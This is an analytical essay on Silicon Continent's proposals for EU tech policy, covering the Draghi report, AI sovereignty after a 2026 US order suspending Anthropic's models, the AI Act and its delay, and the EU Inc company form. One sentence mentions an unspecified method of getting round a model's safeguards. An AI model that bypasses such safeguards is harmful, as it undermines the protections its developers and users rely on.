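# Silicon Continent's reform proposals for European tech and AI policy

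## Who writes Silicon Continent, and what its reforms are meant to achieve

Silicon Continent is a weekly newsletter about why the European Union has fallen behind the United States and Asia in artificial intelligence, innovation and growth, and what might change that. Luis Garicano and Pieter Garicano started it in 2024. Luis is a professor of public policy at the London School of Economics and earlier taught for a decade at the University of Chicago's business school. He sat in the European Parliament from 2019 to 2022. Pieter is managing editor of Works in Progress, a magazine owned by the payments company Stripe. The two disclose on the newsletter's front page that Pieter received a grant for the blog from Emergent Ventures, an American funding programme.

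Their best-known demand is that the EU repeal or suspend the AI Act, which regulates AI systems by the risk of their use and general-purpose models by their capabilities. They also want a company form that works the same way in all 27 member states, a more complete single market, integrated capital markets and a different way of making law. The two do not always put their names to the same proposals. Of twelve Silicon Continent posts from the spring and early summer of 2025, Luis signed ten, mostly on finance and the single market, and Pieter signed two.

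### How the EU makes law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has the sole right to propose most laws. A bill then goes to the European Parliament, whose members (MEPs) are directly elected, and to the Council, made up of national ministers. Parliament and the Council each settle their own amendments. Negotiators from all three institutions then bargain over a common text in meetings called trilogues, and the bill becomes law once Parliament and the Council both adopt that text. The process can be slow. Bracy, in *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*, describes twelve hours of talks on amending the AI Act that began on 28 April 2026 and ended early the next morning without a deal.

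Some EU laws are regulations, which apply directly in every member state. Others are directives, which each state must first write into its own law, so one directive can turn into 27 rather different statutes. An omnibus bill amends several existing laws at once, and it has become the Commission's preferred tool for cutting red tape. Researchers at Fudan University count ten omnibus packages since February 2025, including the Digital Omnibus, which reopened the AI Act for amendment.

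### What Draghi found, and where the newsletter disagrees

The newsletter's front page opens with a quotation from Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank. The European Commission asked him to study Europe's economic position, and his report, *The future of European competitiveness* (2024), has framed the argument since.

Draghi's central finding is that EU productivity, measured as output per hour worked, rose from 22% of the American level in 1945 to 95% in 1995 but has since fallen below 80%. He attributes most of this divergence to digital technology. Excluding the main information and communications industries, productivity grew by 0.8% a year in the US between 2000 and 2019 and by 0.6% in the ten EU countries with usable data, and adjusting for the rest of the EU brings the difference close to zero. This accounting exercise does not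 test causes, and Draghi concedes that it may understate the role of technology, because American banks and professional firms also became more productive by adopting it. Part of the gap therefore seems to come from Europe's failure to use digital tools, as well as its failure to make them.

Draghi wants the EU to close the innovation gap, lower energy prices while it decarbonises, and depend less on others for security and critical supplies. Much of his remedy is integration. Between 2008 and 2021, founders in Europe created 147 "unicorns", start-ups later worth over a billion dollars, and 40 of them moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the US. Draghi blames much of this on a fragmented market and some 100 tech-focused EU laws. He also wants the EU to align its industrial, competition and trade policies.

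All this needs extra investment of around 5% of EU GDP every year, compared with the 1–2% that the Marshall Plan added in recipient countries. The law firm HSF Kramer puts the sum at €750–800 billion a year in *Draghi Report makes wide ranging recommendations to boost European competitiveness*. Private investors have historically supplied about four-fifths of investment in the EU, but Draghi doubts they would finance most of the extra investment without public support, and he asks for some joint EU funding.

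The think tank Bruegel (2024), where Luis Garicano is a non-resident fellow, praised the Draghi report's diagnosis in an early review but found its recommendations less convincing. Silicon Continent takes a similar view. It accepts that tech explains the gap and that the missing single market is Europe's greatest problem, but it disagrees with Draghi on industrial policy. Its post *What Draghi gets wrong* defends the EU's existing antitrust rules against his plans to give future innovation more weight in merger decisions and to relax the limits on state aid. The post argues that such changes would replace economic tests with political discretion, and that large firms are good at politics. It cites Cowgill, Prat and Valletti, who found that mergers between listed American firms raised the firms' lobbying spending by 30%.

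Telecoms is the main example. Draghi thinks that low prices have starved European operators of the profits they need to invest. Silicon Continent replies that Europeans pay around €15 a month for mobile service while Americans pay €43, and that nobody has shown telecom incumbents to be a source of technological progress. The price comparison does not really answer Draghi, who grants that prices are lower and complains about investment. The point about incumbents is stronger. The two sides are closer than the post's title suggests, since Draghi also rejects national champions and wants public support to go to sectors, not chosen companies. Unlike Silicon Continent, he trusts officials to keep to those principles once they have discretion.

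### Using AI or building it

The proposals rest on two premises. The first is that Europe gains most by using AI widely, whoever makes it. *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe* (2026), by Pieter Garicano and his Works in Progress colleague Simon Grimm, makes this case most fully. They argue that poor countries have caught up by importing foreign technology. Singapore, Taiwan and South Korea grew rich inside global manufacturing, while Mexico, Argentina and Brazil lost much of the twentieth century trying to replace imports with domestic goods. (South Korea and Taiwan fit this argument imperfectly, since their governments also supported domestic industries.) Garicano and Grimm see dependence on American AI as a larger version of Europe's bargain with Google, which made a lot of money there while Europeans got Search, Maps and Gmail.

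Europe could instead try to build its own frontier model, but a similar effort has failed before. In 2005 France and Germany set out to create a rival to Google called Quaero. They fell out, the Germans split off their own project, Theseus, and both had ended by 2013. Competing in AI takes far more money. Garicano and Grimm point out that Meta will spend $125 billion this year, more than Germany's $114 billion defence budget, and has offered researchers over $100 million each, yet still cannot catch the leaders.

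A European runner-up would also earn little along the way. In a lawsuit, a trade or a contract bid, the side with a slightly better tool can win everything, so customers want the best model and pay little for the next one. Mistral, the French company that is the EU's main contender, reported revenue of less than 1% of Anthropic's. "Buy European" rules would create revenue for such a firm, but if they meant worse models, European customers would get poorer answers and weaker security. Garicano and Grimm admit that all this depends on the leaders continuing to pull away. If progress slowed, European companies could catch up.

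They would rather national governments used the powers they already have over energy, planning, labour markets and tax. Germany could restart its nuclear plants to lower electricity costs. The Netherlands could loosen the planning laws that hold back ASML, which builds the machines used to make advanced chips. Every European data-centre operator they interviewed said nobody would build at scale in Europe without subsidies, partly because power is so expensive.

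The post appeared on 14 June 2026, two days after a US government order that gave the other side its best argument. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government ordered the company on 12 June to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most powerful models, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic complied by switching both models off for all customers. It understood that the government was responding to a method of getting round Fable's safeguards, and it considered that method minor. The Next Web (2026) reported that European governments, companies and research institutions with early access to Mythos lost it without notice, and that Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance".

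The Mythos shutdown convinced many European politicians that relying on foreign technology is risky. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, collected their reactions, including that of the former French prime minister Édouard Philippe, who compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. According to EU figures she cites, the bloc relies on non-EU countries for more than 80% of its technology. The Commission had already proposed the European Technological Sovereignty Package on 3 June to reduce this reliance. Among other things, the package aims to triple data-centre capacity within five to seven years. It would need an estimated €422 billion over a decade, and the Commission has not decided who will pay. The competition economist Cristina Caffarra, who founded EuroStack, an initiative for European-owned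 digital infrastructure, dismissed the package as "very feeble".

Shamir (2026), an analyst at the research institute RAND Europe, makes a more careful version of the case in *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*. Shamir accepts that European subsidies cannot match American spending and uses the same comparison with Meta, but gives $125 billion as the company's total capital expenditure, whereas Garicano and Grimm give it as spending on chips. Shamir still wants Europe to build its own capacity and court the American labs, because either alone leaves it exposed. Data centres are central to the plan because the labs are short of computing power, and Europe would be harder to cut off if it hosted a good deal of it. Anton Leicht, a former sceptic, goes further in *The Moonshot* and now thinks that a sovereign frontier effort might become the only option left.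 A reader who commented under the *Nineteen thoughts* called its target a straw man, saying that the sovereignty movement expects to rely on American technology for a long time and wants European-owned models alongside it so that foreign owners cannot take all the profit.

In reply, Garicano and Grimm say they suspect that Washington wanted to shut Fable down for everyone, including Americans, and used export controls because they were the quickest way to do it. If so, later restrictions should be narrower. They add that heavy European use offers some protection, because American companies will fight to keep their customers, as Nvidia has lobbied to sell chips to China. They doubt that the EU would do well as a bloc in a stand-off, because its eastern members need American troops to deter Russia and might give way.

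Later events have mostly supported this reply. The government lifted the controls after 18 days, as Axios reported in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). But Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that an earlier, partial relaxation gave access to more than 100 US-based companies and federal agencies, which suggests that nationality played some part. Anthropic also promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release. In Bove's account, Anthropic and Washington resolved the dispute between themselves, and European customers had no role. Shamir's plan has a similar weakness. As one of Shamir's readers observed, the order bound Anthropic as an American company and would have done so wherever the servers were.

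Silicon Continent's earlier post *The smart second mover* argued for adoption on the grounds that models were becoming a cheap commodity, so the profit would go to whoever used them best. It also warned against leaving European industry as a mere user of foreign AI while a few American gatekeepers took the value. By June 2026 Pieter Garicano and Grimm no longer thought models were a commodity. After using Fable, they found it painful to go back to an older Anthropic model. If they are right, dependence is riskier, because without a good substitute a cut-off hurts more and the seller can charge more. Shamir, who thinks rival models are good enough for most work, has less reason to worry about losing one. Garicano and Grimm make a strong case that a European frontier model is a bad bet, but they have not shown that dependence is safe. The two camps agree on practical measures more than they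 acknowledge, since cheaper power and faster planning would help Europe whether it hosts American models or trains its own.

### Why Brussels keeps legislating

The other premise is that EU institutions reward passing laws more than repealing them. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, written about a year after the Draghi report, argues that EU officials make their careers by legislating because they cannot spend. The EU's budget is about 1% of its members' gross national income, and the Union cannot tax people directly. A Commission director-general in charge of housing, for example, where the treaties give Brussels little power, would get a better post by getting a housing law passed. MEPs would help because making laws is their job, and ministers in the Council could look busy without upsetting anyone at home. Repeal attracts no such support, because the people who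 would have to undo a law are the ones who fought over every detail of it, and they would have to admit that they were wrong.

Luis Garicano's *The compliance doom loop* (2024) adds a mechanism that works outside the institutions. He borrows it from the economists Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, who studied how talented people divide themselves between productive business and rent-seeking, which means making a living from rules and privileges without adding to output. Normally, when many people enter one occupation, its rewards fall and others go elsewhere. This correction can fail with rent-seeking. As more people go into it, they bring more rules, which make business less profitable. If the rewards of business fall faster than those of rent-seeking, the next graduate has even more reason to avoid business, and the economy can get stuck that way. Garicano's example is Spain,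 which had no frontier AI company when it set up an agency with ten departments to supervise AI. He proposes a regulatory pause, the repeal of the AI Act and the EU's sustainability-reporting directive, and expiry dates for new rules.

Luis supports these claims with numbers, mostly from the second volume of the Draghi report. The rules that apply to an average Danish firm grew by 63% between 2001 and 2023. Yearly compliance costs for smaller chemical companies rose from €332,500 in 2014 to €577,000 in 2023. The later post relies on Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting of the AI Act inside the Commission. He told the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* in September 2025 that ChatGPT arrived when the Council was a week from finishing its position, and that lawmakers then hurriedly added rules for general-purpose models. He said everybody wanted to get a law passed because their terms were ending in 2024.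 He would now stop the Act or change it substantially.

The numbers show that the burden is growing, but they are much weaker evidence of the cause. The Danish figure combines EU and national rules, and the Danish state has plenty of tax revenue. Another of Luis's examples, the growth of Stanford University's administration, is not European. If rules and administrators multiply in all these places, a small budget in Brussels cannot be the only cause. The panic and electoral calendar that Mazzini describes might rush a rich government just as easily. Mazzini also helped write the law he wants to undo, which should be rare if the theory is right.

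EU institutions also don't lean the same way in every field. The economists Gutiérrez and Philippon found that EU institutions are more independent, and enforce competition more strongly, than any member state ever did, because countries that share a market will accept a tougher regulator than they would choose at home. Silicon Continent relies on this strict enforcement when it defends EU antitrust against Draghi.

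The Commission has also dropped its proposed AI Liability Directive from its 2025 work programme, as Tech Policy Press recounts in *Europe's deregulatory turn puts the AI Act at risk*. In 2026 Parliament and Council amended the AI Act itself, two years after passing it. So the strong claim that nothing in the system encourages it to correct itself no longer holds. The weaker claim that little does so has held up better. The Fudan University researchers write that Parliament and Council tend to defend the balance they first struck, and the early omnibus bills cut reporting duties, raised thresholds and extended deadlines but left the substance of the laws alone.

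## Repealing or suspending the AI Act

Silicon Continent bases much of its case against the AI Act on a hypothetical start-up. Pieter Garicano described it in *The Strange Kafka World of the EU AI Act* in October 2024, as a company that wants to sell an AI tutor it has built in Europe. The Act classes many educational systems as high-risk, along with systems for hiring, policing and essential public services, and AI inside regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. A company must meet strict requirements to sell a high-risk system, and Garicano lists fourteen for the tutor.

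The start-up must set up a risk management system, train on suitable data, write technical documentation, log what the system does and make its output interpretable. It also needs human oversight with a stop button, cybersecurity, and a quality management system that keeps monitoring the product after sale. It must keep records for ten years. Garicano also lists an authorised representative in the EU, an outside certificate, a fundamental rights impact assessment, a declaration of conformity and an entry in an EU database. A mistake could cost €15 million or 3% of revenue, whichever is higher.

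### The tutor and the bank teller under the law's own text

Several items on this list are wrong for a European start-up. It does not need an outside certificate. Under the rules on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, most providers of systems listed in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, assess their own compliance through "internal control", with no outside body involved. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, confirms that within Annex III only biometric systems can require an outside assessor. The tutor company still has to work through the requirements and answer for the result, but it need not wait for an inspector or pay one. (The Commission does have the power to impose outside assessment on the other uses later.)

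According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, the fundamental rights assessment is the duty of certain deployers, meaning the organisations that use a system. These include public bodies and private providers of public services, so the school would have to do the assessment, not the start-up that makes the tutor. The school may reuse an assessment the start-up has already carried out, and a sensible start-up would probably prepare one to win the sale, so it could still bear some of the cost. Only companies established outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative, according to the European Commission's *Article 22* page.

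Garicano also applies the wrong cap on fines to the firm in his example. Large companies face the higher of the two caps, but small and medium-sized ones, including start-ups, face the lower, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* page. For a start-up with a turnover of €2 million, the maximum fine would be €60,000, not €15 million.

That leaves eleven of the fourteen duties, plus a self-assessment in place of the certificate, which is still a lot for a company with a handful of employees. A year later, Silicon Continent returned to the tutor example, citing a real American entrepreneur who said in Palo Alto that he would stay out of Europe because his product would soon be illegal there. It would not be illegal, though he would need the authorised representative. The Act does ban AI that infers pupils' emotions in educational institutions, so the tutor could not detect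 a child's frustration and adapt to it. The high-risk category also concerns AI used in educational institutions, so a company that sold only to parents for home use might be able to argue that it falls outside the category.

Garicano's bank teller example is much worse. He writes that an AI teller using real-time biometric data would need two humans to supervise it. The Act does have a two-person rule, but according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, it applies only to remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by comparing their faces or other traits with a database. Nobody may act on such a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. The recital behind the rule, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, cites the serious consequences of a wrong match and allows the system's operator to be one of the two people. A teller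 that compares a customer's face with the photograph on that customer's own account is checking a claimed identity, which is a different task. Even if a bank used remote identification, it would need the two people to confirm the match, not to supervise the teller.

### Who carries the burden

Garicano's criticism of enforcement is stronger. He counts more than 55 authorities, apparently by adding the Commission's AI Office to two authorities in each of the 27 member states. Market surveillance authorities investigate and fine companies. Notifying authorities supervise the bodies that certify products, so a tutor company that needs no certificate would rarely deal with them. It could still face 27 market surveillance authorities, or more if federal countries split the job, and each must have staff who understand AI, cybersecurity, data protection and fundamental rights. Garicano doubts that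 a German state like Mecklenburg-Vorpommern could find such people. Hanane Taidi, head of the trade association for companies that assess compliance, told Euronews (2025) that many member states had missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities.

The 2026 amendments centralised part of this work, but mostly to the benefit of large firms. They gave the AI Office sole charge of supervising providers that build an AI system on their own general-purpose model, and of systems that belong to very large online platforms. There are exceptions, including for regulated products and some bank and police systems, but none for education. A big AI company that built a tutor on its own model would therefore answer to the AI Office, while a European start-up that rented the same model would usually answer to national authorities. Garicano had complained in 2024 that incumbents cope better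 with many regulators, and the amendments reduce the number that some incumbents face.

His best argument is that documentation and a quality system cost much the same for a hundred customers as for a million, so the smallest firms pay the most per sale. The Act softens this with simplified forms and a requirement that quality systems be proportionate to a company's size. But neither post includes an estimate of what the tutor company would spend, so it is hard to tell whether the duties would put it out of business or only inconvenience it.

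Garicano also claims that the Act penalises the most valuable uses of AI. His rule of thumb is that a system whose decisions affect somebody will be high-risk, while one that does menial work, such as filtering spam or polishing a document's language, will not. This makes the category too broad. Writing software and designing products can be very valuable, and neither is on the high-risk list. The Act also presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used 10^25 floating-point operations, but the extra duties fall on the model's maker, not on start-ups that build on it. The claim is more accurate for schools and public offices, where Garicano expects some of the largest efficiency gains and where many uses are on the list.

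### Does the Act explain Europe's lag?

Silicon Continent reports that American companies produced 40 large foundation models in 2024, Chinese companies 15 and EU companies three, and it argues that the Act is widening the gap. The Act can hardly have opened the gap, since its rules for general-purpose models took effect only in August 2025 and its high-risk rules still do not apply. Companies may hold back in anticipation of the rules, as the American entrepreneur did, but the productivity gap that Draghi describes has been growing since the mid-1990s. Garicano conceded in 2024 that many of the AI companies' complaints concerned other laws. Meta blamed data protection law for keeping its new models out of Europe, and Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms.

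The GDPR would also restrict the tutor, and repealing the AI Act would leave those rules in place. The product improves by recording everything a pupil does, but the GDPR requires a company to collect only the data it needs for a stated purpose. The GDPR also gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions that significantly affect them, and its preamble adds that such decisions should not concern a child. Silicon Continent concludes that a fully automated tutor would need human review at each step. That seems too strong, because choosing a pupil's next fraction exercise is hardly a decision with significant effects, though deciding which pupils move up a class would be.

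The GDPR has applied since 2018, so researchers can look for its effects. Draghi says it has raised the cost of data for EU businesses by 20% relative to American ones, and Silicon Continent points to research that finds it harmed start-up funding. This makes it plausible that another broad digital law would be expensive. But the comparison with the AI Act is loose, because the GDPR reaches almost any firm that handles personal data, while the AI Act's high-risk duties apply to particular uses. An estimate of what firms pay also leaves out what people gain from more privacy.

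### The case for checks before release

The European Commission defends the rules by arguing that people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision. Its *AI Act* page gives the example of someone unfairly disadvantaged by a system when applying for a job or public benefits. The page also lists exam scoring as a high-risk use because it can shape a person's career. One of Garicano's readers argued in the comments that some safety testing and documentation seem in order if an AI is going to teach children.

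Draghi would rather judge AI after the fact, by its real-world capabilities and demonstrated risks. This works well when the harm is visible, as when a teacher notices that an AI tutor keeps setting exercises that are too hard and stops using it. But a rejected job applicant sees only the rejection. To discover that a hiring tool marks down a whole group of people, an investigator needs records of how it treated thousands of applicants. The Act's logging and documentation duties exist partly to provide such records, so judging AI after the fact depends on some of the duties that Draghi wants to suspend. It does not obviously depend on all of them, and because harm from a tutor is easier to see than harm from a hiring tool, there is good reason to doubt that both need the same set.

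### Start again, shorten the list or suspend

Garicano would prefer to start from scratch, and he wants the Commission to bring forward its review of the Act, planned for 2029. Starting over would take a new law, and EU institutions rarely undo laws they have passed.

He also mentions an easier route, which is for the Commission to amend Annex III by a delegated act. The Commission adopts such an act itself, and it takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months. Removing tutors from the annex would permanently free the start-up from the high-risk duties and leave the rules on hiring in place. This remedy best fits the evidence in the two posts, since the tutor is their only detailed example that is largely accurate. It would not change the systemic-risk rules or the ban on reading pupils' emotions.

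In a speech on 16 September 2025, Draghi instead called for the EU to suspend the high-risk stage of the Act until it better understood the drawbacks. Suspension is quicker to agree on than repeal because nobody has to admit that the law was a mistake. But it helps young companies less, because their investors will ask what happens when the suspension ends.

Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's main drafter, goes further than Draghi. He wants to stop the law or change it substantially, and he now doubts whether lawmakers should regulate AI technology at all. He thinks they should have closed specific legal gaps instead. His view carries weight because he knows the text and has little to gain from disowning it. But his main complaint, that lawmakers panicked after ChatGPT appeared, concerns the rules for general-purpose models. As Silicon Continent acknowledges, the education category predates the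 panic, so haste cannot explain the tutor's problems.

### What the EU changed in 2026

The EU chose a delay, through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025. Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June 2026 and the Council followed on 29 June. The resulting Regulation 2026/1744, dated 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply.

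Those rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, a delay of sixteen months, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products of Annex I, a delay of a year. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt until their makers significantly change the design. A tutor company that launches before December 2027 could therefore sell an unchanged product for years without complying, although few software companies go long without changing their products. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include those for state schools, must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

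Lawmakers justified the delay by saying that the technical standards and the national authorities were both behind schedule. A harmonised standard lets a company show that it meets the law by following a published specification, instead of working out for itself what "appropriate" data or oversight means. Laura Caroli, in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, points out that these standards are voluntary and that the Act could legally apply without them, because companies can prove compliance in other ways. She thinks the member states' delays matter more, because the enforcement structure is legally necessary.

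The EU also relaxed some duties. Companies must now support their employees' understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level. Firms that have outgrown the small and medium-sized category get simplified documentation and, for most breaches, the lower cap on fines. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger people or property. Machinery moves from the Act's main high-risk regime to machinery safety law, though the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to that law by August 2028.

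The amendments made the law stricter in one area. From 2 December 2026, they ban AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for this purpose. It also covers general image generators if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the maker has not taken reasonable steps to prevent it.

Annex III and most of the duties Garicano lists did not change. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), calls the amendments more cosmetic than real. She praises the new ban because it fixes a specific problem, and wishes the rest of the reform had done the same. She argues that a start-up that does not know which procedure applies to it may be just as unsure when the new deadline arrives. Even finished standards may disappoint, because the same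 ones are meant to serve hospitals, police forces and schools.

Raposo also expects little help from regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test a product under an authority's supervision before selling it. The reform gives countries another year, until August 2027, to open one, and lets the AI Office run an EU-wide sandbox with priority for smaller firms. Participants who follow the agreed plan in good faith avoid administrative fines but remain liable for any harm they cause, so they invite close scrutiny and get little beyond advice in return.

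Her criticism is fair for the uses in Annex III, including the tutor, but too harsh for makers of machinery, who did get a different regime. She also objects that only a few frontier developers can tell whether a model has crossed the 10^25 threshold. This objection does not seem serious, because hardly anyone else trains models near that size. She agrees with Garicano that complicated rules favour companies with plenty of lawyers, but she wants a better-designed Act, whereas he wants to start again.

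The EU has delayed the high-risk rules, which gives Draghi part of what he asked for and supporters of repeal much less. Draghi wanted time to find out whether the rules were a mistake. The EU is instead using the delay to prepare for enforcing them, and the preamble to the amendments promises not to reduce the level of protection.

Changes to the GDPR belong to the other half of the package, a separate bill that would also amend cybersecurity law and combine the EU's rules on non-personal data into one act. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* also describes a later "digital fitness check" of the combined effect of all these laws, which the Commission plans to adopt in the first quarter of 2027. If the Commission then proposed a law to shorten the high-risk list, Parliament and the Council would have about eight months to pass it before the high-risk rules apply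 in December. The Digital Omnibus on AI took slightly longer to pass, so a delegated act would be the safer way to exempt the tutor from those rules.

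## A single European company form for firms that want to grow

A start-up in Lisbon that wants to open an office in Berlin may need a second legal entity, a new employment structure, another compliance system and a new VAT registration, all before it closes its next round of funding. If it later has to wind up, its creditors will rank differently in each country. Luis Garicano and the economist Ulrike Malmendier use this example in *Calling something the 28th regime does not make it one* (2026), which appeared on Silicon Continent in March and as an opinion piece in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* and *Le Monde*. They argue that Europe has enough start-ups but too few that become large companies, so reform should concentrate on growth.

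The remedy they discuss is a "28th regime", an optional set of EU-wide company rules that a firm could choose instead of one of the 27 national systems, which would all remain in force. Enrico Letta, a former Italian prime minister, proposed a "Simplified European Company" in his 2024 report on the single market. A few months later, Draghi proposed an "Innovative European Company" for innovative start-ups. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) summarises both ideas. Hallak's briefing for the European Parliament, *The 28th regime corporate legal framework*, adds that Letta's code could expand to cover insolvency, employment and tax.

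That expansion matters because a company form alone would solve only part of the Lisbon firm's problem. Company law covers voting rights, directors' duties to shareholders and share transfers, but not employment contracts or VAT. One reader of the article asked why European start-ups don't incorporate in Delaware and operate at home, as Californian ones do. They can, but a Delaware company with staff in Berlin still has to deal with German employment and tax law.

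### Why few firms chose the Societas Europaea

The EU has offered a European company form since 2004, the Societas Europaea (SE). Garicano, Holmström and Petit (2025), in *The Constitution of Innovation*, put the number of SEs at 3,000 to 5,000, out of 23 million corporations in the EU. (Bengt Holmström is a Nobel-winning economist at MIT, and Nicolas Petit is a law professor at the European University Institute.)

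They blame the SE's design. An SE has to follow the EU regulation, the national law that implements it, ordinary national company law and its own statutes. Before the company can exist, its founders must also negotiate with employee representatives from every affected member state over employees' rights to information, consultation and sometimes board seats. Hallak also cites as obstacles the €120,000 capital requirement and the rule that an SE can be formed only from existing companies, through a merger, a holding company, a joint subsidiary or a conversion.

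Two founders with an idea therefore cannot start an SE, so the comparison with 23 million corporations is rather unfair. Most of those companies are small and had no use for an SE. The SE's record shows that a form with heavy formalities will not attract start-ups. But it cannot be used to tell how much the references to national law contributed to that failure, because the other requirements would have kept start-ups away anyway.

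René Repasi, the German Social Democrat who leads Parliament's work on the new regime, draws a different lesson from two lighter company forms that the Commission proposed later. Repasi (2026), in *Draft report on the proposal for a regulation of the European Parliament*, attributes their failure to become law largely to weak social safeguards. Both accounts may be right, which would make it hard to design a new form that governments accept and firms use. Governments agreed to the form with strong worker participation, but few firms used it, and the lighter forms that firms might have used were never adopted.

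### Covering fewer firms to offer them more

In November 2025, Garicano and colleagues called for a fully supranational regime, with no recourse to national company law. Companies would complete every legal step from formation to dissolution digitally, with few formalities, and take disputes to new specialised EU courts. The regime would govern only the internal affairs of companies, which would still have to obey mandatory national laws wherever they operated. Any business could opt in. Garicano and colleagues expected competition with the national systems to show which national rules help the economy and which protect incumbents.

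By March 2026, Garicano and Malmendier had concluded that governments fear this competition. If every company can join, each government imagines the regime replacing its own company and labour law, and demands exceptions until the regime has little value left. Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible, had already promised unions that national rules on collective bargaining, board representation and labour would stay in place.

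Garicano and Malmendier would therefore admit to the regime only young, independent, unlisted companies that can show potential to grow across borders, through evidence such as venture funding or cross-border activity. These firms would get a genuine EU register, standard investment documents and share classes, simple procedures from formation to dissolution, and one place to register for VAT, file returns and claim refunds. Common labour provisions could apply to founders and key employees above certain income and ownership thresholds. The regime could start as an experiment, with a review after five years.

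This version would help the Lisbon start-up more, because the November plan did not cover VAT or labour rules. It would also put less pressure on national systems, since established manufacturers and family restaurants could not leave their national regimes, however bad those were.

The entry conditions are hard to apply. A start-up usually has neither venture capital nor customers abroad on its first day, so it might have to begin as an ordinary Portuguese company and convert later. A company that goes public would no longer be unlisted, and one that sells itself to a larger company would no longer be independent. Garicano and Malmendier want more such exits but don't say whether the company would then have to leave the regime.

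### What the American evidence shows

Both texts cite the finding that late-stage American firms became four times more likely to attract investors from other states after the National Securities Markets Improvement Act of 1996. The act let companies sell shares privately across the country without meeting each state's separate registration rules. The finding comes from *The Deregulation of the Private Equity Markets and the Decline in IPOs* (2020), by the economists Michael Ewens and Joan Farre-Mensa.

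This is decent evidence that duplicate rules keep distant investors away, but weaker evidence for a new company form, because the American reform changed the rules for selling shares and firms benefited without changing their legal form. The nearest European equivalent would be part of the capital markets union. The law also took effect just as the dot-com boom was starting, so any estimate has to separate its effect from the general surge of investment in technology. The "four times likelier" figure does not show how common such investment was before, or whether the firms that received it grew faster.

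The study also links the reform to the decline in stock market listings, because companies with plenty of private money could put off going public. The American precedent is therefore not encouraging for Garicano and Malmendier's complaint that European founders find it too hard to list their companies.

### Is EU Inc 27 different regimes?

The Commission published its version, EU Inc, on 18 March 2026. It is a regulation, not the directive that Garicano, Holmström and Petit had feared. Anyone may form an EU Inc, and existing companies may convert into one. Individuals who use the standard template can register online within 48 hours for at most €100. The business register then passes the details to other authorities, so the company receives its tax and VAT numbers without applying again.

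The company form has no minimum capital requirement. Companies can issue shares with different voting rights, and shareholders can transfer shares digitally without a notary. A common stock option scheme harmonises when employees pay tax, so they don't owe it before they receive any money. Solvent companies get a fast-track liquidation, and innovative start-ups also get a simplified insolvency procedure.

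The Commission estimates that 308,000 companies would together save between €328 million and €440 million over ten years, or about €1,100 to €1,400 each. Garicano and Malmendier called a reported figure of around €400 million a rounding error beside internal trade barriers that cost hundreds of billions. The comparison is a little unfair, because the estimate covers administrative costs and leaves out any extra growth from easier funding, which is the main purpose of the new company form. But the direct savings for investors are small, at €1,780 to €2,850 on a €500,000 sale of existing shares.

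Their more serious criticism is that EU Inc would amount to "27 different 28th regimes". They were judging a leaked draft, but the published text has the features they objected to. A company registers in one member state, and that state's law applies to anything the regulation doesn't cover. National courts handle disputes. Each state sets the criteria for deciding when a start-up can no longer pay its debts. The Commission would develop a central register, but only later.

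Even so, the charge is overstated. The regulation itself covers directors' duties, conflicts of interest, voting rights, share transfers, capital and dividends, which is most of what the November paper proposed for a 28th regime. An investor would find the same basic rules in Lisbon and Berlin. Garicano and Malmendier also objected that every new company would still need a notary's approval. But the Commission refers to "administrative, judicial or notarial control", so a notary is only one option, and the €100 cap includes the cost of the check.

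Courts are a more likely source of divergence. Hallak reports that the *Financial Times* commentator Martin Sandbu and the lobby group Allied for Startups both criticised the reliance on national courts, which may interpret the same article differently. EU Inc is closer to a single company form whose gaps each of the 27 member states fills in its own way. It would help the Lisbon start-up raise money from a German investor, but would be much less help in hiring in Berlin.

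### How far the treaties allow the EU to go

The Commission had a legal reason to keep EU Inc within national law. It based the proposal on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, which lets the Council adopt single-market laws by qualified majority. The EU's Court of Justice requires such a law to bring national laws closer together. A company form wholly apart from national law would leave those laws unchanged, so it would probably need Article 352, which requires unanimity.

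Garicano and colleagues are right that their reforms need no new treaty. But if all 27 governments must agree to a regime, each can demand the exceptions that weakened the SE.

Article 114 does not cover tax or employees' rights either, and common VAT rules also require unanimity. The Commission argues that its stock option provisions are only a means to the proposal's main aim and do not set out to harmonise tax. Garicano and Malmendier treat the stock option scheme as proof that the EU can be ambitious when the target is narrow, and they ask why it can't do the same for tax filing and some labour rules. These legal limits are part of the reason. Agreeing on when to tax one kind of pay is also a much smaller step than creating a single VAT channel, and even the smaller step worried governments. In the spring, a note for ministers from the Council of the EU (2026) listed the legal basis,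 tax and insolvency among the issues that needed clarification.

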